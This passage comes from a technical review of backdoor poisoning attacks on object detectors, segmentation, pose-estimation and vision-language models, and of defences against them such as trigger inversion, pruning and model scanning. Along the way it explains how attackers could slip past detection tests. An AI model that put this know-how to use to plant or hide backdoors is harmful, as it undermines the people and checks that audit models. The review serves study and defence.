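The full attack pastes photographs of a mug, taken from several sides, into the training images at varied positions and sizes. The table compares it with a *BadNets* trigger in a fixed position. "Trained" is the success rate with the trigger in the top left corner, and "average" is the average rate over a grid of positions across the image. Both rates are for triggers 50 pixels wide.

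| Goal | Fixed trigger: trained / average | Mug: trained / average | Clean mAP@50 with the mug |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every object becomes "person" | 85.23% / 4.45% | 84.72% / 82.60% | 70.19 |
| Every label moves to the next class | 84.77% / 7.25% | 83.05% / 79.07% | 70.04 |
| Invented objects of one class | 100.00% / 27.40% | 100.00% / 99.60% | 72.15 |
| Invented objects of random classes | 100.00% / 58.25% | 99.74% / 96.85% | 64.44 |
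| All objects vanish | 96.66% / 16.15% | 97.69% / 90.57% | 71.12 |
| Objects of one class vanish | 99.55% / 9.72% | 99.78% / 99.41% | 71.71 |

When tested across the image, the mug trigger succeeded 91.35% of the time and the fixed trigger 20.54%, averaged over the six goals. With triggers 70 pixels wide, the averages were 87.35% and 19.41%. Testing only at the trained position would have missed nearly all of this difference.

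The clean detector's mAP@50 was 72.24. The mug attacks lowered it by about 2.3 points on average, mostly because of the attack that makes the detector report nonexistent objects of random classes. The fixed triggers lowered it by about 1.2 points. *DETOUR* reports that the older attacks lowered mAP more than the mug attacks did, but its average for the older attacks includes two blended patterns that lowered mAP much more than the *BadNets* trigger did.

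The success rates for false labels may be too high. The paper describes them as a percentage of objects, but its formulas for these attacks count a picture as a success if at least one object gets a wrong label of the required kind. The formulas also leave out whether the detector returns the true label as well, the omission that Dunnett and colleagues criticise.

The test does not isolate the effect of viewing angle, because the researchers chose one view at random for each position and did not report results by angle. They inserted the mug digitally, so the images lack the shadows, reflections and motion blur of a real mug in front of a moving camera.

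In one of the paper's side experiments, the researchers added very faint patterns to the images. The backdoor seemed to work almost everywhere, but the detector correctly labelled only 40% to 60% of the objects in clean images, compared with over 90% for a clean model. They conclude that the detector could not pick up the faint trigger and instead learned to label objects "person" too often. A high success rate is therefore evidence of a backdoor only if performance on clean images stays high.

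### Segmentation: a small patch that relabels a whole car

Segmentation models assign every pixel to a class such as car, road or sky. Testers measure their performance on clean images by mean intersection over union (mIoU). For each class, they divide the number of pixels in both the predicted and correct masks by the number in at least one of them, then average the results over all classes.

In segmentation, a trigger can change the labels of far more pixels than it covers, because the model classifies each pixel partly from its surroundings. Suppose a patch 20 pixels wide sits in the middle of a car 160 pixels wide and moves with it. If the attacker labels the entire car "road" in the poisoned training images, the model learns to use the patch as evidence that the pixels around it are road.

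In *Poisoning the Pixels*, Zhang, Tian and colleagues (2026) sort backdoor attacks by whether the original label and the label it is changed to are for countable objects, such as cars and people, or background, such as road and sky. They chose one example of each of the four combinations. Two further kinds of attack restrict when the backdoor works. An instance-level attack changes the labels of only the objects that carry a trigger, and a conditional attack works only when a second feature, such as a red car, is also present.

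Their success rate counts pixels:

ASR = victim pixels labelled as the target class / all victim pixels

If a car covers 10,000 pixels and the model labels 9,400 of them "road", the attack's success rate is 94%. A second metric, the mIoU of triggered images excluding the victim pixels, shows whether the model still labels the rest of the scene correctly.

The table shows the success rates on BDD100K, a dataset of driving scenes. The number after each slash is the change in clean mIoU, in points. Without a backdoor, the mIoU was 63.21% for ConvNeXt-T, 58.88% for PSPNet and 60.62% for DeepLabV3.

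| Change | ConvNeXt-T | PSPNet | DeepLabV3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car → person | 93.52% / −0.56 | 90.88% / −8.35 | 93.71% / −3.19 |
| Car → road | 94.28% / −0.11 | 93.30% / −1.04 | 90.98% / −2.72 |
| Road → car | 98.35% / −0.61 | 97.81% / −9.12 | 95.92% / −1.89 |
| Pavement → road | 93.15% / −0.39 | 93.16% / −9.79 | 90.52% / −3.19 |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that the attacks largely preserve clean performance. This is true of ConvNeXt-T, but three of the four backdoors in PSPNet lowered it by more than eight points. Most of their further experiments used ConvNeXt-T, where the drop was smallest.

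The position of the patch mattered more when the attack changed a car's label to road than when it changed the label to person. For car to road, the success rate was 94.28% with the patch at the centre of the car, 88.85% at a random place on it and 70.14% outside it. For car to person, the rates for the same positions were 93.52%, 92.82% and 90.20%.

The attack needed several patches to relabel a large area reliably. For relabelling pavement as road, the success rate was 48.64% with one patch, 93.15% with five and 94.88% with ten. Pavements often stretch across much of the picture, so extra patches probably bring more of their pixels close to a trigger.

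A search program selected the shape, size, number and transparency of the patches, but the search seems to have added little. Success rates for each kind of attack were within three percentage points of one another whether the patches were circles, squares, triangles or a bat-shaped logo. The main results also do not match the settings the search selected. For the pavement-to-road attack, the search selected ten triangles, but the 93.15% in the main results equals the figure given elsewhere for five patches.

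The choice of victim class had a much larger effect. The researchers picked pairs of classes that a segmentation model represents in similar ways, and also tried to turn other objects into road:

| Object turned into road | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Car | 94.28% |
| Bicycle | 79.68% |
| Bus | 78.50% |
| Person | 74.98% |
| Truck | 72.64% |
| Rider | 40.54% |
| Motorcycle | 40.51% |
| Train | 1.43% |

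They attribute the failure on trains to the small number of trains in the dataset, and also find that the attack succeeds more often when the two classes are more similar. The success rates above 90% in their main results therefore come from favourable pairs of classes. Pedestrians were harder to erase than cars, though the attack still worked on three quarters of the pixels. The target class mattered much less, as the attack relabelled cars as any of eleven kinds of background with success rates of 90.58% to 94.28%.

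The instance-level attack caused a single car to be labelled as road with a success rate of 90.76%. In the conditional attack, between 89.67% and 92.04% of the pixels of triggered red cars were labelled as road. The researchers report only the success rate and the two mIoU scores for this attack. Showing that the colour condition held would also require the trigger's success rate on cars of other colours.

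The main results used a poisoning rate of 20%. At 5%, the success rates for the four basic kinds of attack were still between 87.94% and 93.49%. Zhang and colleagues also rebuilt three older attacks for the same model. These used a black line, a grid-shaped patch and a Hello Kitty logo to turn objects into background, and had success rates of 18.15%, 78.59% and 83.14% respectively.

Transformers were about as vulnerable as convolutional networks. On three of them, the four basic attacks succeeded on 90.23% to 98.23% of the victim pixels. The paper also tests attacks on SAM 2, a model that outlines whatever object the user points to without naming it. These attacks aim to make it produce a distorted mask, an empty mask or a mask where there is no object, and their reported success rates were between 90.82% and 91.66%. Those rates are hard to interpret because the formula above counts pixels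 with a target class, which SAM 2 does not output, and the paper gives no other formula. All these tests used digital patches, so they do not show how well a printed patch would work on a moving car.

### Pose estimation: people who shrink to a point

A human pose estimator returns the positions of a person's keypoints, such as shoulders, elbows and knees. The COCO dataset defines 17 keypoints per person. Some models compute the coordinates directly. Others produce a heatmap for each keypoint, which is a grid with a score for every possible position, and pick the position with the highest score.

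To make a person vanish, the attacker needs a false label that does not look like a person, so another person's pose will not work. In *Invisibility Cloak*, Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2024) tried three such labels. The first puts all the keypoints on one spot. The second sets every heatmap to zero. For the third, they ran a clean model on landscape photographs without people and averaged the distorted skeletons it returned, which were similar for all the photographs.

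The trigger was a red 16 × 16 pixel square in the middle of a 256 × 256 image, covering 0.4% of its area. Only 100 training images contained it, which is 0.08% of COCO and 0.4% of MPII, another dataset of human poses.

Zhang and colleagues score predictions on clean images by how close the keypoints are to the true ones. On MPII, for example, a keypoint counts as correct if it is within half a head's size of its true position. The attack success rate is the same score on triggered images, with the attacker's keypoints in place of the true ones, so it does not measure the share of people who vanished.

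The landscape skeleton had the highest success rate on all three single-person models. That rate was higher than the clean model's score on clean images, which is plausible because the false pose is the same for every triggered image, while the true pose varies. The single spot came second and the empty heatmaps third. On clean images, the backdoored models performed about as well as a model without a backdoor. The attack also worked on a model that handles several people at once, though less well.

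When the researchers then varied the trigger, success rose with its size up to 16 × 16 pixels and levelled off there. Success also levelled off at 100 poisoned images. The trigger worked better in the middle of the picture than in any of the other eight positions tested. Red was clearly the best of five colours, followed by green and blue, with black and white the worst.

They explain the result for black and white by how often these colours appear in photographs, which fits the success of the green squares on CIFAR-10 and TinyImageNet. For red, they point out that people notice it easily, as with traffic lights, but how human eyes respond to red does not explain why a network should learn it faster than green.

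They also report that more accurate pose models are less vulnerable. But they measure vulnerability as the attack's success rate divided by the clean model's score, so the ratio falls as the clean score rises, even if the success rate stays the same. The least and most accurate of the three models have clean COCO scores of 50.1 and 75.8, and a success rate of 60 would give them ratios of 1.20 and 0.79. The most accurate model was also tested on a different dataset with a different measure, so the comparison is weak evidence.

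Whether a system misses the person depends on the software that uses the model's output. The backdoored model still returns a full set of keypoints. Even when the heatmaps are empty, the program has to pick a position for each keypoint, so it puts all 17 in a corner of the picture. A car that first runs an object detector to find people might still detect the pedestrian. Zhang and colleagues mention this as a possible defence, but note that an attacker could plant a backdoor in the object detector too.

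### Vision-language models

A vision-language model takes an image, usually with a question, and returns text. A false output can be a wrong answer, a description that leaves something out, or a phrase the attacker chose. Because the output has no box or mask to compare, a tester has to decide which texts count as a successful attack. This is simple when the attacker's target is a fixed phrase. If any wrong answer counts, the tester needs a clean model for comparison, as with other untargeted backdoors.

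The patch in *Backdoor Learning in Language Models and Vision-Language Models* worked wherever the researchers put it, so the trigger does not have to be tied to an object in the scene.

More parties are also involved in producing these models than in producing a lane detector. Developers often make a smaller model by distillation, in which a student model learns from the outputs of a larger teacher. *As Student Rollouts Continue, Visual Backdoors Keep Growing* (November 2026) reports that a visual backdoor can become stronger during distillation. If so, testing the student early in training could underestimate the backdoor in the finished model.

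### Which outputs change most easily

In both detection and segmentation, attacks succeeded most often when they made the model report objects that weren't there. In *DETOUR*, adding false objects of a single class had the highest average success rate, at 99.60%. In *Poisoning the Pixels*, making the model label road as car was the most successful of the four basic attacks on all three models. This may be partly due to how success was measured. A false box counts as a success even if all the true boxes remain, and for the road-to-car attack the researchers count only the pixels in the area where the car should appear.

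When the attacker could only poison data, erasing an object was much harder in a detector than in a segmentation model. On COCO, UBA and Align erased 28.65% to 44.36% of objects from the output of FCOS and Faster R-CNN, while poisoning alone made a segmentation model label more than 90% of car pixels as road. This is probably because each of a car's pixels adds to a segmentation model's loss, whereas an erased object in a detector accounts for only a few boxes among many background ones. UBA erased 97.89% of objects on DINO, which shows that the difficulty depends on the detector's design.

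The attacks differ greatly in how much of the training set they poisoned and in what they cost on clean images:

| Attack | Poisoning rate | Loss of clean performance |
|---|---|---|
| BadDet+ on COCO | 50% | 0.8 to 6.0 points of mAP |
| Mug trigger in DETR | 30% or 70% | 0.1 to 7.8 points of mAP@50 |
| Segmentation, four basic kinds | 20% | 0.1 to 9.8 points of mIoU |
| Pose estimation | 0.08% to 0.5% | Little change |

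The researchers chose these rates, and lower ones might have worked. Still, the pose attack needed very few images, probably because its false answer is always the same. Performance losses vary as much within a task as between tasks. The same kind of backdoor reduced DINO's mAP by about six times as much as Faster R-CNN's, and the pavement backdoor reduced PSPNet's mIoU by 25 times as much as ConvNeXt-T's.

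## Finding and removing pixel triggers

A program with access to a model's weights can use them to search for a trigger, which nobody could find by trying patterns at random. It calculates how a small change to each pixel would affect the output, then adjusts the pixels step by step until the label changes. If the model has a backdoor, changing very few pixels should be enough to force one label on every image. Wang, Yao and colleagues turned this idea into a test for backdoors in *Neural Cleanse* (2019), and most later trigger-inversion methods build on it.

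### The smallest mask for each label

The test uses the mask-and-pattern formula, x′ = (1 − m) ⊙ x + m ⊙ t. An attacker chooses m and t, and the defender searches for them. For each label y, the program looks for the mask and pattern that make this sum as small as possible over a set of clean images:

L( f(x′), y ) + λ |m|

The loss L is small when the model gives the altered images the label y. |m| is the sum of the entries in the mask, so a solid 4 × 4 square has a size of 16. The weight λ sets the penalty for a large mask. The program adjusts λ during the search so that more than 99% of the images still get the label y. Mask entries can have any value between 0 and 1 because the program improves the mask in small steps, which would be impossible if each pixel had to be either fully kept or fully replaced.

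The program repeats the search for every label. If a 16-pixel yellow square makes a model label any sign "speed limit", the smallest mask for "speed limit" cannot be larger than 16 pixels. The other labels have no such trigger, so to make the model label every sign "no entry", for example, the program has to change enough of each picture to outweigh the sign itself.

Suppose a model has nine labels and the search finds these mask sizes:

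| Label | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mask size | 66 | 58 | 14 | 71 | 63 | 57 | 75 | 60 | 69 |
| Distance from the median | 3 | 5 | 49 | 8 | 0 | 6 | 12 | 3 | 6 |
| Anomaly index | 0.34 | 0.56 | 5.51 | 0.90 | 0.00 | 0.67 | 1.35 | 0.34 | 0.67 |

The median mask size is 63, and the median distance from it is 6. Multiplying 6 by 1.4826 gives 8.9, an estimate of the standard deviation if the sizes follow a bell curve. Each label's anomaly index is the distance of its mask size from the median, divided by 8.9. Wang and colleagues flag a label if its mask is smaller than the median and its index is above 2, so they would flag label 3. Medians suit this test because one tiny mask barely changes them. With the ordinary mean and standard deviation, label 3 would score only 2.7, because its own mask inflates the standard deviation.

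The six backdoored classifiers tested, which covered digits, traffic signs and faces, all had an index above 3, while the clean versions of the same models stayed below 2. In a face model with 1,283 labels, the test found the right label but also flagged 23 others. False alarms are unsurprising with so many labels, because about 2.3% of values on a bell curve, or about 29 of 1,283, lie more than two standard deviations below the middle. However, the clean version of that model had no false alarms.

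The search also returns a pattern. For the four models with *BadNets* triggers, this pattern was in the right place but not identical to the original. For a white 24 × 24 square, the recovered mask had a size of 171 instead of 576, probably because part of the square was enough to activate the backdoor and the search penalises every extra pixel.

### Searching without a mask

The mask also makes the search harder. Tao, Shen and colleagues point out in *Better Trigger Inversion Optimization in Backdoor Scanning* (2022) that the program has to improve two quantities that are multiplied together, and often gets stuck on a poor combination. It tends to leave many mask values between 0 and 0.1. Each changes its pixel only slightly, but the pattern fails if they are deleted.

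Their method has no mask. Each colour value of each pixel gets two adjustable numbers, a for brightening and b for darkening:

x′ = x + 255 s(a) − 255 s(b), where s(a) = ½ (tanh a + 1)

The program then sets any result below 0 to 0 and any result above 255 to 255. The function s is S-shaped and nearly flat at both ends. It adds only 0.01 to the pixel value when a = −5, 127.5 when a = 0, and almost 255 when a = 5. A second term in the search penalises the total change across all pixels. Because the curve is flat near zero change, the search can leave most pixels almost unchanged. A single curve running from full darkening to full brightening would be steepest at zero change, so the search would rarely stop there.

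Tao and colleagues compared their search method with the one from *Neural Cleanse* on an ImageNet classifier without a planted backdoor. Each method searched for a pattern that makes the classifier label loggerhead turtles as kangaroos. The *Neural Cleanse* pattern changed about 27,000 of the image's 50,176 pixels and succeeded on 28% of new turtle images. Their own pattern changed 822 pixels and succeeded on 70%. When they cut the *Neural Cleanse* pattern down to 822 pixels, its success rate fell to 22%.

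The improvement was smaller for detecting planted backdoors. Replacing the search in an existing scanner with the researchers' own raised the scanner's accuracy by 2% on 300 models from TrojAI, a backdoor-detection competition run by the US intelligence research agency IARPA. The original scanner was already close to 90% accurate.

### Searching other spaces

A program that looks only for replaced pixels may miss a trigger made with an image filter or a warp. In *UNICORN*, Wang and colleagues therefore search for the transformation as well as the trigger. They use one neural network to approximate the transformation and another to approximate its inverse, and applying both in turn must return almost the original picture.

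The program has so much freedom that it could find a distortion that forces a label without using the backdoor. To prevent this, the program must also find a small part of the model's internal signals, about 10%, that produces the target label when the remaining signals come from other images. For one network, the recovered triggers succeeded on an average of 94.25% of test images with this requirement and 64.56% without it.

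On another CIFAR-10 network, *Neural Cleanse* recovered patch triggers almost as well as *UNICORN*. Its patterns forced the target label on 92.40% of images, compared with 99.61% for *UNICORN*. For a warp trigger, the rates were 61.90% for *Neural Cleanse* and 99.95% for *UNICORN*. For three photo filters, *Neural Cleanse* reached 63.63% to 73.93% and *UNICORN* reached 94.57% to 97.50%. All of these results come from models with backdoors, so they don't show how often either method would raise a false alarm on a clean model.

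### Triggers that are not small

The outlier test stops working when the trigger is too large for its mask to stand out. In the example with nine labels, a mask of 45 would have an index of 2.02, but a mask of 46 would have an index of 1.91 and go undetected. In *Neural Cleanse*, Wang and colleagues enlarged a white square on traffic signs and found that the test failed once the square exceeded 14 × 14 pixels, or 19% of the image. The limit was about 18% for handwritten digits and 39% for the face model with 1,283 labels.

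Whole-image triggers can exceed these limits while remaining faint. A pattern blended over a 32 × 32 image with α = 0.2 has a mask size of 0.2 × 1,024 = 205, slightly more than the 196 of an opaque 14 × 14 square. The search may still find a smaller mask, because a model can learn to respond to part of a trigger. For four models with warping backdoors, *Neural Cleanse* gave indices of 1.03 to 1.74, all below the threshold, whereas the method of Tao and colleagues gave 2.25 to 3.15. They found that the models had learned simple features such as curly lines, which need few pixels.

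Scattering the pixels does not by itself defeat the test, because the mask size |m| is the same whether 16 pixels touch or not. However, in an attack like BadLANE, many different scattered patterns activate the same backdoor, and the search returns only one of them. *Neural Cleanse* describes a smaller case, a traffic-sign model with nine identical square triggers in different places, all leading to the same label. One run found only one of the squares, and it took three rounds of searching and retraining to bring the attack success rate below 5% for all nine.

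An attacker can also evade the test by adding backdoors to several labels, so that no single small mask is an outlier. Suppose four of the nine labels in the example have masks of size 14 and the others have masks of 57, 63, 66, 71 and 75. The median is now 57 and the median distance from it is 18, so the four small masks have an index of only 1.6 and the model passes. On traffic signs, the test became unreliable when more than 8 of the 43 labels had backdoors. The affected labels still had smaller masks than the rest, so a person could notice them in a list of mask sizes.

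Detectors can also mistake clean models for backdoored ones, because clean models can have small triggers that nobody planted. Tao and colleagues call these natural backdoors. For instance, if one person in a face dataset always wears the same unusual glasses, a model may learn to associate the glasses with that person. Changing 22 of the 1,024 pixels was enough to make a clean CIFAR-10 model classify 85% of ships as planes. That is about the size of a 5 × 5 *BadNets* square, although this pattern only had to work on ships. A small trigger is therefore weak evidence of tampering unless the triggers for other labels are much larger.

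### A limit on strength instead of size

*Neural Cleanse* sets how often the pattern must work and then minimises its size. In *CLIP-Inspector*, Jindal, Anand and colleagues (2026) instead limit how much the pattern may change each pixel and measure how often it works.

The method is designed for CLIP, a vision-language model that classifies an image by comparing it with short texts such as "a photo of a dog". Companies can adapt CLIP to their own classes by keeping its weights fixed and training a small additional network that adjusts the text for each image. A dishonest training service can put the backdoor in this small network, where methods that examine CLIP's image encoder would not find it.

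For each candidate class, the program searches for one pattern that raises the class's score above that of every other class when added to any image. The pattern can change each colour value by at most 4 of the 255 levels. The search needs 1,000 unlabelled images that show none of the classes. If a class has a backdoor, the search should find its pattern easily, and the pattern should work on most new images. The program combines these two signs into one score per class and flags the model if any class's combined score is at least two standard deviations above the average.

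The test set contained 50 models, with one clean and four backdoored models for each of ten datasets. The comparison uses AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen backdoored model gets a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen clean one. Random guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5.

| Method | AUROC | Target classes found, of 40 | Other classes flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Neural Cleanse* | 0.495 | 4 | 140 |
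| Tao and colleagues | 0.687 | 24 | 55 |
| *CLIP-Inspector* | 0.973 | 37 | 3 |

*CLIP-Inspector* classified 47 of the 50 models correctly, missing two backdoored models and flagging one clean one. The 94% accuracy is less impressive because calling every model backdoored would have scored 80%. The AUROC is not inflated by the larger number of backdoored models, but it depends on only ten clean ones.

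The comparison puts the older methods at a disadvantage because none of the four attacks used an ordinary opaque patch, and two spread a faint pattern over the whole image. In one attack, the attacker's limit of 4 levels matched the limit in the search. But *CLIP-Inspector* also found the target class for all ten models with a more visible blended trigger, so its success does not depend entirely on that match. All three errors occurred on datasets with classes that are hard to tell apart, where the model was often wrong on clean images. Jindal and colleagues acknowledge this as a limitation.

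### Why object detectors are harder to test

Triggers are harder to search for in detectors than in classifiers. A classifier with 80 labels requires 80 searches, one for each label. In a detector with 80 classes, a backdoor could turn any class into any other, which gives 80 × 79 = 6,320 pairs to search, and the trigger may work only on or near certain objects. A trigger can also make the detector miss objects, report ones that aren't there or put them in the wrong place. *ODSCAN* (Cheng, Shen and colleagues, 2024) notes that SSD, a common detector, produces 8,732 candidate boxes for each image and discards all but about eight. It discards them in abrupt steps, so a search program cannot trace how a small change in a pixel affects the final list. *Django* (Shen, Cheng and colleagues, 2023) points out that earlier search methods assume a trigger affects every object equally, which is not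 true of detectors.

*ODSCAN* uses several shortcuts to make the search manageable. It first looks for pairs of classes that the model tends to confuse in a suspicious way, since poisoning leaves such traces. It searches only near objects, because a trigger rarely has a consistent effect on a distant object. It also treats a box that seems to move as two simpler changes, in which the original box becomes background and a background box becomes an object. This lets the search use the same kind of loss as for a classifier.

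*ODSCAN* took first place in round 13 of TrojAI, which covered four kinds of backdoor in object detectors. It had an AUROC of 0.926, compared with 0.763 for the runner-up, and took about seven minutes to scan each model. In round 10, which had fewer designs and only one dataset, it came second with an AUROC of 0.951.

### Counting a detector's raw predictions

*Detecting Backdoors in Object Detection via Pre-NMS Prediction Distribution Shift* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, August 2026) describes DistScan, a method that detects backdoors without searching for a trigger. It relies on the observation that the proportions of classes among a detector's candidate boxes reflect how common each class was in the training data. Poisoning disturbs these proportions, even on images without the trigger.

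The program runs the detector on clean images and collects its candidate boxes before the detector removes duplicates. It discards boxes with a confidence below 0.0005 and counts the rest by class. It then compares each class's share of the boxes with its share of the training data using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which averages how far each set of shares is from the midpoint between them. If the training data contain 50% cars, 30% people and 20% bicycles, a detector that predicts 52%, 29% and 19% has a divergence of about 0.0002, and one that predicts 35%, 25% and 40% has a divergence of about 0.025. A threshold between these two values would flag only the second detector.

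The tests covered 288 object detectors and three attacks, which make a detector mislabel every object in the picture, miss every object, or fill the scene with objects that aren't there. DistScan's average accuracy was 96.99%. Half the models in each comparison had a backdoor, so *ODSCAN*, which classified every model as clean, was 50% accurate.

*ODSCAN*'s result is consistent with its success in the competition, because its shortcuts assume a local trigger and a particular change of class, and these attacks have neither. *DistScan* also reports that *ODSCAN* looks for a patch of one solid colour and fails on patterns such as a chessboard. Scattered pixels in many shades of brown would presumably cause the same difficulty.

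DistScan's reported accuracy is probably higher than it would be in practice, because the researchers set the threshold for all three methods to the value that gave the best accuracy on the models they were testing. DistScan's AUROC, which does not depend on a threshold, ranged from 0.91 to 1.00. On 360 further models with other attacks and designs, its AUROC averaged 0.87, compared with 0.58 for *ODSCAN*.

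The method also depends on its settings. For the detector Faster R-CNN, the program has to use cropped pictures of single objects. With whole scenes, average accuracy on one dataset dropped from 96.30% to 67.59%. Raising the confidence limit from 0.0005 to 0.001 caused a similar drop on another dataset. The defender also needs to know the class shares in the training data, which an untrusted supplier could misreport.

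A user can also check each image as it arrives instead of testing the model beforehand. Flipping or padding the image can stop a fixed trigger from working. In *Test-Time Backdoor Detection for Object Detection Models*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) alter the foreground and background of each image and measure how much the detector's confidence in the objects it finds varies. They report a 30% improvement in AUROC over earlier defences.

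### Retraining and pruning

The simplest way to try to remove a backdoor is fine-tuning, which means training the model a little longer on clean images. It often fails because those images do not contain the trigger, so training on them barely changes the weights that respond to it, as with the corner pixel in the linear model.

A defender can use a recovered trigger to make the missing examples. In *Neural Cleanse*, Wang and colleagues took a tenth of the training images (all of them for the smallest dataset), added the recovered pattern to a fifth of these and kept the correct labels. They then trained the model for one epoch, a single pass through the images. The table gives the success rate of the attacker's original trigger.

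| Model | Before | After clean images only | After images with the recovered trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 99.90% | 93.37% | 0.57% |
| Traffic signs | 97.40% | 95.69% | 0.14% |
| Faces, 1,283 people | 97.20% | 95.10% | 6.70% |
| Faces, 65 people | 97.03% | 93.30% | 6.09% |
| Faces, Trojan square | 99.90% | 10.91% | 3.70% |
| Faces, Trojan watermark | 97.60% | 0.00% | 0.00% |

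Clean accuracy fell by at most 3.6 percentage points. In the last two models, the attacker had designed the trigger to excite particular neurons and then adjusted the model around them. Training on clean images was enough to disrupt these backdoors, but it had little effect on the four models that had learned theirs from poisoned data.

Pruning switches off neurons instead of retraining them. The defender compares the model's internal signals with and without the recovered trigger, then switches off the neurons that differ most. In the four models with poisoned data, pruning at most 8% of the neurons in the last convolutional layer brought the attack's success rate below 1% and reduced clean accuracy by less than 0.8 points. In the face model with 1,283 people, pruning the second-to-last layer instead reduced clean accuracy from 97.55% to 81.4%.

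These repairs need a recovered trigger, but the studies of lane detectors tested repairs that do not use one. In the BadLANE experiments, 50 epochs of fine-tuning reduced the attack's success by 7.41%. An attack meant to shift the lines scores about 53% on that measure even when it fails, so the backdoor may have lost more than 7.41% of its strength, but most of it remained.

Liao and colleagues report that fine-tuning lowered DBALD's success rate from 74.19% to 63.68%. Heavy pruning lowered it to 15.87%, but clean accuracy fell from 74.20% to 21.19%, leaving a useless detector that places only about a fifth of the points correctly. The low success rate is also not good evidence that the backdoor is gone, because a detector that can hardly place any line will also fail to place the attacker's false one.

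Adapting a model to a new task is also a form of fine-tuning. When Gu and colleagues adapted their traffic-sign network to Swedish signs, they retrained only the final, fully connected layers. This left the convolutional layers unchanged, including the neurons that responded to the trigger, so part of the backdoor survived. A user who adapts a downloaded model this way should therefore not expect the retraining to remove a backdoor.

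### Other patterns that activate the same backdoor

After repairing a backdoored model, researchers usually test whether the original trigger still works. In March 2026, Abad and colleagues argued that this test is not enough, because other patterns may activate the same backdoor.

Their argument concerns the features, the list of numbers that the network passes to its last layer to be turned into class scores. For each backdoored model, they average the features of clean images and of the same images with the trigger, and take the direction d from the first average to the second. Moving the features along d raises the score of the target class much more than the others. Any change to the image that moves the features this way therefore makes the target label more likely, whether or not it resembles the trigger.

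A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 numbers, which the tested ResNet-18 reduces to 512 features. If the network were linear, at least 3,072 − 512 = 2,560 independent changes to the image would have no effect on the features, and adding any of them to a working trigger would give another working trigger. A real network is only roughly linear over small changes, and pixel values have limits, but many different images can still lead to nearly the same features.

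Abad and colleagues tested the direction d by moving the features of 100 clean images along it, without changing the pixels. The target label's average probability rose from about 7% to 90% when the features had moved 60% as far as the trigger moves them, and to nearly 100% at the full distance.

The researchers then searched for new patterns by changing each image in small steps, rewarding changes that raised the target label's probability or moved the features in direction d. The table shows the results on CIFAR-10 after two published repairs, BAN and NAD. BAN fine-tunes a model while disturbing its neurons in the most harmful way it can find, and NAD trains the model to imitate the internal attention of a clean one.

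| Original attack | Original trigger after BAN | New patterns after BAN | Original trigger after NAD | New patterns after NAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *BadNets* | 11.73% | 80.88% | 8.92% | 63.38% |
| Blended image | 9.44% | 87.48% | 7.86% | 79.11% |
| Warp | 8.58% | 81.96% | 10.37% | 68.06% |
| Image-dependent | 21.13% | 74.22% | 10.43% | 85.02% |

The repairs brought the success rates of most of the original triggers close to the 10% expected by chance. Retraining with the original trigger and correct labels gave a similar result for every attack except the image-dependent one, whose trigger still partly worked.

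These success rates do not prove that the backdoor survived. The program computes a separate pattern for every image, as one would to make an adversarial example, and adversarial examples also fool clean models. Abad and colleagues showed that the original triggers do not work on clean models, but they report no targeted search on clean models. On backdoored models, an ordinary search that ignored d also reached 98.18% for *BadNets* on CIFAR-10. The new patterns move the features further along d than the ordinary search's patterns do, but the program's objective favours this movement. Running both searches on clean models that had gone through the same repairs would show how much of the remaining weakness comes from the backdoor.

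*Neural Cleanse* reports a search for the trigger in a face model backdoored with the Trojan square. The search found a single pattern that worked on nearly all images, although it was in a different place and less than a tenth of the size of the original. When Wang and colleagues pruned 30% of the neurons in one layer to disable the recovered pattern, its success rate fell to 10.1%, but the attacker's trigger still worked on 87.3% of images. Retraining with the recovered pattern did remove the original trigger, so the outcome depended on the method of repair as well as the pattern.

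Abad and colleagues propose that defences should remove the sensitivity to the direction d instead of the response to one pattern of pixels. They do not test such a defence, but they found that retraining on the new patterns with correct labels hardly helped. For *BadNets* on CIFAR-10, a fresh search on the retrained model succeeded on 97.24% of images. They also leave open whether one fixed alternative pattern can work on many images and in several models. They say finding such a pattern would be the strongest evidence for their account.
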